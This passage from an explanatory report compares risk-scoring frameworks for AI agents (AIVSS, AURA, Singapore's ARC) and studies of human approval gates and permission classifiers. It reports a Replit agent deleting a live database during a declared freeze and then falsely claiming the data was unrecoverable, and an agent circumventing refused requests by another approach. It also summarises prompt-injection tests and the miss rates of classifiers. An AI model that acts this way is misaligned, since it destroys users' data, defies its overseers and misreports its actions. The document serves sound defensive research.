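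The mitigation factor has the opposite problem, because it multiplies the whole score. Moving the ungoverned refund agent from weak to partial mitigation takes off 1.4 points, nearly as much as three full factors. With strong mitigation, no agent can score above 6.7, so an assessor who calls the controls strong rules out a High rating, whatever the flaw. A strong rating can even bring the result below the flaw's own CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the floor, as it does for the refund agent that scores 4.3.

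OWASP stops the factor at 0.67 because it believes no control can remove all the risk from an agent that behaves unpredictably. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why the limit is 0.67 rather than 0.5 or 0.8. This figure influences the result more than any other, but it is not yet based on measurements. OWASP says its designers agreed on the figure, calls it provisional, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

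An earlier version of AIVSS shows how much these design choices affect the score. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, uses version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score with the sum of the factors and then applies the multipliers. With no mitigation, the ungoverned refund agent would score (5.0 + 7.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 5.8 under that version, and the governed one 3.9. Version 0.8 gives them 8.4 and 6.5, which puts each agent one band higher for the same flaw. Anyone comparing AIVSS scores from different reports needs to check which version each report uses.

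Averaging could also make an agent look safer than its worst flaw warrants. For example, one threat in that analysis has a CVSS score of 8.9 but an AIVSS score of 6.3. The newer formula corrects this unless there is mitigation.

### What the numbers can support

OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, so they rank findings without measuring how far apart they are. The step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Assessors should not average scores across findings. They should go by the band a score falls in and treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent.

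This is good advice, but the formula's internal scoring does not follow it. It adds ten ordinal scores as though each half point meant the same thing. Taking instructions in ordinary language, which nearly every agent built on a language model does, adds as much to the score as moving money without approval. The bands also bring back some of the false precision, since a single half-point judgement moves the governed refund agent from Medium to High.

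The worked examples suggest that the system may not separate agents very well either. By CVSS alone, three of the ten are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. Once the agents' factors are included, seven are Critical and three are High. High scores are expected here, because the examples are serious risks with no credited mitigation. But when nearly every risk is rated urgent, a security team can't learn much from the ratings about which to address first.

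In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten risks. They put access control violations first and untraceability among the lowest, though some explained that poor records make other failures worse. The average rankings were fairly close, spanning 31% of the possible range. OWASP sees this as support for a weighted score, but the formula gives all ten factors equal weight. It also calls the survey a form of external validation, although the respondents had contributed to the project. They may well be right about access control, but the survey collected only their opinions and no data on outcomes.

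A more basic limitation is that AIVSS can only score flaws, but an agent can do serious harm with software that works as designed, as in the PocketOS deletion. At the shop, the refund tool works correctly even when the agent refunds the wrong customer. An assessor could describe the missing control as a flaw, as OWASP does with logs, but would then have to answer questions about an attacker who may not exist.

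If the assessor entered a CVSS score of 0, the formula would still return 6.8 for the ungoverned agent and 2.9 for the governed one. OWASP does not propose using the system this way, but the result shows how much of an AIVSS score can come from the agent rather than the flaw. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals over many conversations, and a CVSS score of 2.1 becomes an AIVSS score of 7.1. OWASP concludes that in such cases, restricting the agent's freedom, tools or memory would help more than patching the flaw.

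*SkillVetBench* (2026) gives some evidence that CVSS underrates this sort of danger. It compares CVSS scores for agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code, with the verdicts of a language model acting as judge. Skills that expose data averaged only 1.84 on CVSS, and those with supply-chain problems averaged 2.30. The judge still rated both kinds as suspicious, because the danger lay in what the instructions would lead an agent to do, or in code that the skill would fetch later. These verdicts are a model's opinion and might be wrong. With a flaw of 1.84, the ungoverned refund agent would score 7.4 on AIVSS, so the added amount corrects for a low starting point, but only if somebody has recognised the problem as a flaw.

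### Rating one action at a time

Other researchers rate the action an agent is about to take, which avoids the need for a flaw. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, break an agent's work into actions and score each along several dimensions, such as privacy, consent and reversibility. The result is a gamma score:

γ = Σ u(d) × [Σ p(c|d) × s(c,d)]

Here s(c,d) is the risk, from 0 to 1, on dimension d in context c, such as an untrusted website. The weight p(c|d) is the importance of context c within dimension d, and u(d) is the importance of that dimension. Dividing γ by the sum of the u(d) weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score out of 100. In the authors' sample thresholds, the software automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies further safeguards to those from 30 to 60, and sends any that score higher to a person.

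Suppose the shop gives reversibility a weight of 2, and consent and privacy a weight of 1 each, with one context per dimension. A £900 refund to a new card might score 0.8 for reversibility, 0.9 for consent and 0.3 for privacy. Then γ = 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.8, and dividing by 4 gives 70 out of 100, so a person has to decide. A £38 refund to the original card might score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives 25, and the software approves it. The same agent with the same credential gets two different ratings, whereas AIVSS would give a single finding one rating.

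Satta Chiris and Mishra give the example of a web agent that is about to send someone's personal details to an untrusted site. The example scores 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because of consent (0.80) and autonomy (0.72). The agent pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address, and verifies the user's identity before it continues. At 0.60, the software would have blocked the action. A language model produces these scores, with human feedback in uncertain cases, and Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that such models can give different answers to equivalent statements. Rewording the question could easily change the score by the 0.02 that separates pausing from blocking here.

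Weighted averages can also hide a serious danger among mild ones. If an action scores 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.1 on four other dimensions of equal weight, its total is 28, and the sample thresholds would approve it automatically. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread, and recommends a closer look when a low average conceals one high score. The shop would need to add that check to its rules.

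Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, propose a similar score for an agent's access requests. It combines the sensitivity of the data, how irreversible the action is, how far the request departs from the agent's usual behaviour, and whether the request fits the agent's task. Each organisation sets its own weights. In their example, an agent has permission to send email, but a message containing financial projections, sent to an outsider at an unusual hour, deserves more scrutiny than a routine reply.

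When a request scores high, a separate model first compares it with the agent's written task, because human reviewers are slow and an attacker could flood them with requests. If the request matches the task, the software may allow the action and record it for later review. Otherwise, it denies the request or refers it to a person. The checking model has to run apart from the agent, since an injection that works on one might otherwise work on both. At the shop, the agent might ask to export the full customer list to answer a question about one delivery. The data is sensitive and the request goes far beyond the task, so the software should refuse it, even if the agent's credential allows the export.

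Both proposals would be more useful than AIVSS for deciding whether to allow a particular refund. They are less useful for deciding how much a missing control should add to an agent's rating, because they assume several controls already exist. AURA needs a person to send risky actions to. The access score needs a written task for each agent and a record of its normal behaviour, and Kurtz and Krawiecka say an organisation cannot implement the model without such foundations. If an agent had no usable log, its score for unusual behaviour could not be calculated.

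### Asking which controls an agent needs

The Singapore government's Agentic Risk & Capability framework (ARC), by contrast, produces no overall number. GovTech Singapore's responsible AI team develops it with the digital ministry and the national cyber agency, according to GovTech's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that Singapore's national framework refers organisations to ARC for sample controls.

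Assessors start with what the agent can do on its own, such as make transactions, run code or send official messages. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* argues that these capabilities are a more stable starting point than a list of tools, because many tools do the same job and one tool may do several. Capabilities are also easier for people without technical training to understand. The refund agent, for example, can make business transactions whichever payment company the shop uses.

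The team then writes down specific risks. Each has a source (a component, the system's design or a capability), a way of failing, and a resulting harm. The failure may come from the agent itself, from someone manipulating it, or from a faulty tool. One risk for the shop could be that the agent misreads a complaint and refunds the wrong customer. Another could be that an attacker's attachment causes it to pay the wrong account. Both involve the same capability but need different controls.

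According to *ARCvisor* (2025), which describes a software tool for these assessments, governance teams set thresholds for impact and likelihood to decide which risks they must address. Each recommended control lowers one or the other. A missing control therefore leaves the impact or likelihood of a particular risk unchanged rather than adding points, and the organisation has to decide whether that is acceptable. The framework also ranks controls by how critical they are, and those at the top level, called cardinal, are compulsory. An agent that lacked a cardinal control would fail the assessment however good its other controls were. Under AIVSS, by contrast, a good score on one factor can make up for a bad score on another.

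*GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a copy of ARC hosted by LatticeFlow, which sells AI assessment, lists 46 risks and 108 controls. The controls include human approval before high-impact actions, logs of all model inputs and outputs, and tokens with only the permissions the task needs. Three of the five governance weaknesses are therefore failures to apply a listed control, which an assessor can record without finding a software flaw or converting the weakness into points.

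However, organisations may implement the same control very differently. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* gives the example of a filter for harmful content. One organisation uses a commercial service with set thresholds and reviews the flagged content weekly. Another, without such a service, starts with a list of forbidden words. Adapting controls this way is sensible, but both organisations can then record that they have the control. Their thresholds for impact and likelihood may also differ, so ARC is better for deciding what one agent needs than for ranking agents across organisations.

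### Whether ratings predict incidents

Ideally, the agents with the worst ratings would turn out to cause the most harm, but none of these systems has shown that they do. OWASP is waiting for data from organisations that use AIVSS. AURA offers only an illustration, and Kurtz and Krawiecka describe their dimensions, weights and thresholds as provisional. ARC's draft list of risks cites a real case or an academic study for each entry. This is evidence that the risk exists, but not of how often it leads to harm or how much a control reduces it.

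The incident figure that Kurtz and Krawiecka cite is a reason to take stolen credentials seriously, but an assessor can't use it to work out how many points a broad credential should add to an agent's score. Cisco Talos found that attacks on identity made up 60% of the incidents it responded to in 2024. That figure covers computer systems in general rather than AI agents, and Talos belongs to Cisco, which sells security products.

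Loss estimates also depend on what counts as an agent incident. Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to a single ungoverned automated agent. A faulty update to security software caused that outage, and no language model was choosing actions. Including it would make losses from agents look enormous but would not help an assessor judge the controls on a refund agent.

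Even a perfect count of agent incidents would not show how much a missing control adds to risk unless we also knew how many agents ran safely. If 100 of 1,000 agents had an incident, 80 of those 100 might have had no approval gate. If 800 of the 1,000 agents had no gate, the incident rate would be 10% both with and without one, so the gate would have made no visible difference. If only 500 had no gate, the rate would be 16% without a gate and 4% with one, or four times as high without it.

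There are also reasons why a fair comparison would be difficult:

- **Riskier agents get more controls.** A shop is more likely to require approval for an agent that moves money than for one that looks up opening hours. Agents with approval gates could therefore have more incidents even if the gates work.
- **Missing logs hide incidents.** An organisation with no usable log may never discover what its agent did, so its record could look better than that of an organisation with good logs.
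- **Serious incidents are rare.** If a control halves the yearly rate from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 agents with the control and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical test. Few organisations have that many comparable agents.

Useful data would therefore include each agent's controls and rating, recorded before anything went wrong, along with how long it ran, how many actions it took, and every harmful outcome or near miss. Somebody who did not know the rating should judge the severity of each incident. Otherwise, a High rating might lead the assessor to describe an incident as serious.

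*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades severity by the worst action an agent took during a run. At level 0, the agent does only what the user asked. At level 1, it attempts the attacker's action but a defence stops it. The levels then rise through drafts, irreversible deletions, messages to outsiders and lasting access for another party. At level 6, the agent sends data outside and then deletes the evidence. The grade does not depend on whether the software had a flaw. It requires a usable log of the run, to which fixed rules are applied so that another researcher can repeat the grading.

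The paper applied the scale to AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions for agents. One defence had an attack success rate of zero, which a yes-or-no measure would have scored as perfect, but the agent still took an action that leaked information beyond its proper scope.

Similar experiments could test the weights in a rating without waiting for thousands of real incidents. Researchers could run the refund agent with all its controls, rerun it on the same tasks with one control removed at a time, and compare how severe its actions were. Because nothing else about the agent would change, the results would not be skewed by riskier agents having more controls. The experiments would not show how often real customers attack a shop, or whether a tired supervisor approves requests as carefully as a volunteer in an experiment.

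Insurers may be better placed to collect the real-world half of the evidence, because they can ask about a client's controls before issuing a policy and will see the claims that follow. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which co-published version 0.8 of AIVSS, works in insurance. But insurers have a commercial interest in how organisations rate their agents, so other researchers would need access to the data before they could rely on the results.

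## Whether human approval stops harmful actions

A rating can credit an agent with human approval even if no one has checked how often the approver catches mistakes. Under AIVSS, the kitchen shop's refund agent scores 0 for autonomy if a supervisor approves every action, even if the supervisor never reads the requests. An approval gate reduces harm only if the software holds each action until a person decides, and that person decides well. Engineers largely know how to build the software, but there is less evidence on how well people decide, and most of it is discouraging.

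### How software holds an action

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes a gate for agents that manage Kubernetes, the software with which many companies run their programs across large groups of computers. The agent cannot reach those programs directly. Its tool calls go through a gateway, which handles a call that needs approval as follows:

1. It suspends the call, so nothing happens until somebody answers.
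2. It shows a person who requested the work, the agent's reason, the exact arguments (the values the agent has filled in) and the result of a dry run, which works out what the call would change without changing it.
3. It ties the approval to that one call with a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and its arguments. If any argument changes, so does the hash, and the approval no longer matches.
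4. It lets the approval expire.

Suppose the shop's supervisor approves a £90 refund to the customer's original card. If the agent then requests £900, or £90 to a different card, the gateway has to request a new approval. The expiry stops the agent from using the approval next week. Neither measure stops it from sending the same £90 refund twice before the approval expires, so the approval should also work only once.

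The dry run matters because the text of a command may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains. The harness in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) goes further than a dry run by running the command provisionally, reporting the actual effects to the approver, and rolling the command back if the approver blocks it. That works for files, but the shop can't roll back an email or a payment to a stranger's card, so it would need a calculated preview for those.

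Showing the supervisor the agent's reason for a request is more questionable, because it may clarify an odd request or lead the supervisor to approve a bad one. When Anthropic let its permission classifier read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier did worse on real cases in which an agent had overstepped. People may be better at discounting a plausible excuse, but an approval step shouldn't depend on that. At least the preview should come from the software rather than the agent.

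### Which actions should reach a person

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, put every action through three stages. Deny rules come first and override everything else. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides whatever is left. If a shop allows refunds under £50 but forbids refunds to a card that isn't on the order, a £40 refund to a new card matches both rules. The software refuses it because it checks the deny rule first.

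Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do. Looking up an order is harmless, so the shop would allow it without approval. A £5 refund is hard to reverse, but the amount is small, so the shop could allow that too. A £900 refund is also hard to reverse and should go to the supervisor because it could lose the shop much more money. The shop should never let the agent delete the customer database, so that request should not reach the supervisor. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

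Podala Narasimha adds the place where the action happens. Programmers try things out in development, rehearse them in staging, and serve real customers from production. The same action can need different treatment in each:

| What the tool does | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read data | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Propose: draft a change or do a dry run | automatic | automatic | automatic, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
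| Act: change something | automatic | staff get a notice | a person must approve |
| Destroy: delete something | a person must approve | a person must approve | refused |

The design in the production column limits interruptions by steering the agent towards drafts. The most destructive actions never reach the approver. Kubernetes itself refuses them, even if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen key, so a tired approver cannot let them through. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well any of this works, and lists approval fatigue among the remaining risks.

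An approval gate can meet most of these requirements and still become a formality. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studied a financial technology startup where every change to the main software needed approval from an account other than its author's, and the approval lapsed if anyone altered the change afterwards. Agents then ran scripts that made following this rule routine. In a typical case, a script brought the change up to date, an engineer approved that final version, the automatic tests passed, and the lead account merged it 0.7 minutes later. The records prove that the software enforced its rule, but not that the engineer read the change.

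### An instruction to wait: the Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that writes programs from plain-language descriptions. The agent deleted the live database during a declared "code and action freeze". Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

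Lemkin had told the agent to wait for his approval. A file called replit.md contained the directive to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he also said he had given the agent an instruction eleven times in capital letters. But no software blocked the agent's actions until he approved them, so written instructions, however often repeated, could only make obedience somewhat more likely. When Lemkin tried to impose another code freeze, the agent broke it almost immediately, and he concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps. An instruction to ask first also failed in the later OpenClaw inbox deletion.

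A real approval gate would probably have saved this database. Lemkin was following the work closely and had just forbidden all changes, so a request to alter the database would have stood out. But Replit used one database for previews, tests and production. A rule like those in the table above could not have distinguished changes to test data from changes to live data, and Lemkin might have faced many requests that looked the same.

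In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Separation is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if no one notices a problem.

After the deletion, the agent also generated a false statement that Lemkin could not restore the data. According to heise online, he lost about 100 hours of work but not the records. An approver who asks an agent whether an action is reversible could get an equally confident wrong answer. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" also deserves caution, because a model can produce a plausible but false account of its behaviour.

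A year later, an astronomy project did the opposite, setting firm limits on an agent but requiring almost no approvals. *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends* (2026) describes an agent that worked on galpy, a software package for studying the motion of stars in galaxies, while its developer was away from 26 July to 9 August 2026. The agent could merge its own changes into a separate development copy once the automatic tests passed. It could not change the main version or the test configuration, because its credential lacked the permission and GitHub, which hosts the code, blocked the updates.

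The agent merged 74 sets of changes in those two weeks without anyone approving any of them. The developer reviewed the accumulated work afterwards and was pleased enough to let the arrangement run for several more weeks. This is one project, judged by the person who set it up, and its tests made mistakes unusually easy to find. Still, it shows how a person can approve the result once instead of every step, provided the agent can't release anything before then.

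### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its permission classifier, the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the decision, including the largest published test of people approving an agent's commands.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running anything dangerous.

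The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Session length did not affect the classifier's block rate.

Even at the start, people approved about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands, so fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure. Anthropic presents the later decline in reviewers' performance as a sign that review becomes a habit, and it probably is. More breaks would at best return reviewers to their starting level.

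The study setting may explain some of the rest. Testers weren't going to lose a database of their own, and they could reasonably assume that the study environment was safe. A programmer with a production system at risk might check commands more carefully. On the other hand, each dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and people who know they are being evaluated have some reason to be careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier beats manual approval. These factors are unlikely to eliminate a gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% figure should not be used as a general estimate of human attention.

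People did much better in a smaller randomised experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions one at a time stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw, letting through 96 of 238 (40.3%). The difference between the two studies shows that catch rates depend heavily on the set-up, so an organisation shouldn't use either study's figure to describe its own staff. The studies differ in their participants, prompts and actions, and comparing them cannot show which of these differences matters.

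Ordinary use gives weaker evidence. Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts in March and 97% by August. The high rate could reflect inattention, but a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% if 97% of the requests were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read the plans, but they may be rejecting clumsy designs rather than dangerous ones, so neither rate measures how well people detect harm.

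The clearest sign of fatigue is that many people turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule that let some commands skip approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 damage reports involved actions that users had set to run automatically. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust, so a vendor could be wrong to treat every approval as a preference for more autonomy.

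### What the classifier misses

The classifier's 11% miss rate in August was lower than the 17% Anthropic reported in March, but this may not reflect an improvement. The tests were different, and the March figure came from only 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In March, the classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

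In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, one user said to clean up a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. At the shop, a supervisor who tells the agent to "sort out Mrs Patel's order" may or may not have agreed to a full refund.

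Auto mode has also been tested against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen auto mode. The miss rate across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with no gate at all, so the models themselves were resisting nearly every attack, leaving little for the classifier to catch.

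The same test's results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative about gates. Attacks on Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is about two-thirds lower. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a newer reviewer, so the figures are a poor guide to which company's product is safer today.

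### Putting a person and a classifier in series

An organisation could use both a person and a classifier. On the August rates, a person alone would pass about 86 of 100 dangerous commands and the classifier alone about 11. If a command runs only when both allow it, and their errors are independent, the share that gets through is:

0.864 × 0.110 = 0.095

So nine or ten would pass. Adding human approval to the classifier prevents one or two more harmful commands in every hundred, but requires a prompt for every action.

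Anthropic's figures also allow a check on the assumption of independence. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

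The classifier and people would both have let through 110 commands, or 10.4%. That is slightly more than if their errors were independent, because people caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Willison points to the 11% that auto mode would not have prevented, and this evidence suggests that having an inattentive person review what auto mode allows would hardly reduce that number.

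The outcome also depends on whether a person can overrule the classifier. Suppose the classifier runs first and sends only the commands it blocks to a person for a final decision. If people behaved as they did in the study, they would approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands. With the 116 that the classifier allowed, 916 of the 1,053 commands (87%) would run, which is slightly worse than the 910 that the testers approved on their own.

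People would probably do better than that in practice, because a rare prompt with a warning is easier to take seriously than the fiftieth routine one. The study did not test such prompts. Until someone does, the shop would be wise to have the software refuse some actions outright, as Anthropic now does by default for sending secrets outside, and to let the supervisor overrule only the rest.

How much the second check helps also depends on the reviewer. A careful one could more than halve the number of bad requests that get past the classifier. If a supervisor stopped 60% of bad requests, as in the smaller experiment, about four in 100 would get past both checks, again assuming independence.

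### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

A classifier that catches 89% of obviously dangerous commands can still do badly when the danger depends on whose property a command affects. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or clearing out old files. Most made the aim clear but left some doubt about which items the agent could change. The researchers had listed the permitted items in advance, and a language model checked each of the agent's 253 attempted changes against that list. A human who rechecked 50 of the model's judgements agreed with 44.

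Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unauthorised changes (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. These rates include changes that auto mode exempts from review. Among the 160 changes that the classifier checked, it allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues say their figure does not contradict the 17% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and somebody had already recognised each as wrong. The stress test deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side. For example, cancelling a colleague's job looks the same as cancelling your own, apart from the name. The test therefore concentrated on the classifier's known weakness, which is deciding how far a user's consent extends.

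In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer products for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). Claude Code's checker missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93%, and the checker in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, missed 80%. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so these tasks gave no good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

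Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, the user might ask the agent to delete old files, while the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. Nobody could have worked out that rule from the request alone. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help.

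Adding one sentence about scope to each request lowered the miss rate on the same recorded actions from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. (The starting rates differ a little from those above because the checkers judged the actions again.) False blocks also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. Missing instructions, rather than poor judgement, therefore seem to account for much of the 81%.

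Some errors remained even when the rule was visible. Codex's checker separately rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 medium-risk actions low for authorisation but approved 16 of them, nearly always noting that the effect was small or reversible. This is a good reason to check deny rules first, so that a low damage estimate cannot override a prohibition.

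Neither study asked people to judge the same actions. Users know which files are theirs, so they might easily do better than the classifier, but only if the approval prompt names the owner. If it shows only a job number, users have to guess, as the classifier does.

### Fewer approvals, in better places

The results so far favour asking people for approval less often and about larger decisions. An agent could ask before it starts work, when it presents a plan, or just before an irreversible action.

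A plan gives the reviewer something worth reading, but approving it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The supervisor might agree to "refund everyone affected by Tuesday's late deliveries", and the agent might then also refund customers whose parcels were late on Wednesday. A hash can't prevent this, because the exact calls don't exist when the supervisor approves the plan. Software would have to check each later call against the plan.

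The plan has to state its limits, for example that the agent may refund only Tuesday's orders, only to the original card, and no more than the delivery charge. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. Approving a well-written plan may therefore prevent more harm than a later check, because both the agent and the classifier act on the limits.

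The weakness of this argument is that the researchers' limits were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and people write worse ones. In the first sample of 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, those who wrote their own standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval about 10 to 40 points). The shop should not expect each busy supervisor to invent the limits. It could write and test a standard set for each type of job, and have the supervisor fill in the date and the maximum.

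A simpler reason to put approval gates only before irreversible actions is that reviewers see fewer prompts. Suppose an agent makes 400 tool calls a day, of which 300 are lookups, 90 are refunds under £50 and 10 are larger refunds. Gating every call would produce 400 prompts, far more than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers blocked only 5%, while gating only the larger refunds would produce 10.

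The shop then has to accept that ninety small refunds could lose it up to £4,500 a day. An agent could also pay out £900 as a series of small refunds that each pass the allow rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes the general point that a sequence of permitted steps can be harmful. A daily limit for each customer would deal with the £900 case. The supervisor's screen should also show earlier refunds along with the new one, though how to show them is an open design question. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) sets up a comparison of four approval screens among 80 volunteers. Two of the screens contain identical facts, but one lists past events by time and the other links them to their combined consequence, so the study can separate the effect of the layout from that of the information.

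A refusal that covers only one exact call still allows similar calls. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. If a supervisor rejects a refund because the customer is under investigation, the software should block all refunds to that customer until the supervisor lifts the block.

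Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice seems to conflict with a study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. It makes sense if people take more care over a few important changes than over a long series of routine prompts. That is plausible, and the case for fewer approval gates depends on it, but the August study did not test it.

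The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Future comparisons will be harder to interpret. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so many of the people who still approve each action will have deliberately switched to manual approval.

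A better trial would randomly assign teams to approve every action, approve only plans, approve only irreversible actions, or rely on the classifier. It would count serious unrequested harm in all sessions, not just flagged ones, since the approval method may affect which sessions get flagged. It would also record how much legitimate work each method delayed or blocked. The graders should not know which group a session came from.

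The shop could test its own supervisor without waiting for that trial. It could plant an occasional wrong refund among the real requests, with the payment disabled, and count how many the supervisor stops. Twenty wrong refunds would be enough to show which of the two published results the supervisor is closer to, because someone who performed like Anthropic's testers would stop about three, while someone who performed like the participants in the smaller experiment would stop about twelve.

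## Whether narrow credentials matter more than other controls

The main argument for putting narrow credentials ahead of other controls is that they limit the damage even if the model makes a mistake and the approver misses it. If a supervisor at the kitchen shop stops twelve of twenty wrong refunds, the agent's credential limits how much the shop can lose on the other eight. But a credential that permits £40 refunds can't prevent a wrong £40 refund. Credentials are also hard to narrow for some agents, because nobody knows in advance what access the job will need.

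### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it is useful even without an attacker. It also makes investigations easier, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

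Their example is an airline where a reservations clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but only boarding staff can print a flight's full passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the clerk has to refer them to a manager.

A related principle is to list what a program may do and block everything else. If the shop forgets to list something its agent needs, the agent's request fails and somebody soon complains. An action missing from a list of forbidden ones would succeed, and perhaps nobody would notice.

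*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains how a program can misuse a privilege even though its code works as intended. In what Hardy calls a nearly true story, customers of the computing company Tymshare used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to the directory where it collected usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. One customer, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

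Hardy argues that the compiler failed because it ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using. Its code had been correct until Tymshare added the permission. Hardy proposed using a capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a ticket instead of a file name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

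### Why an agent is easy to confuse

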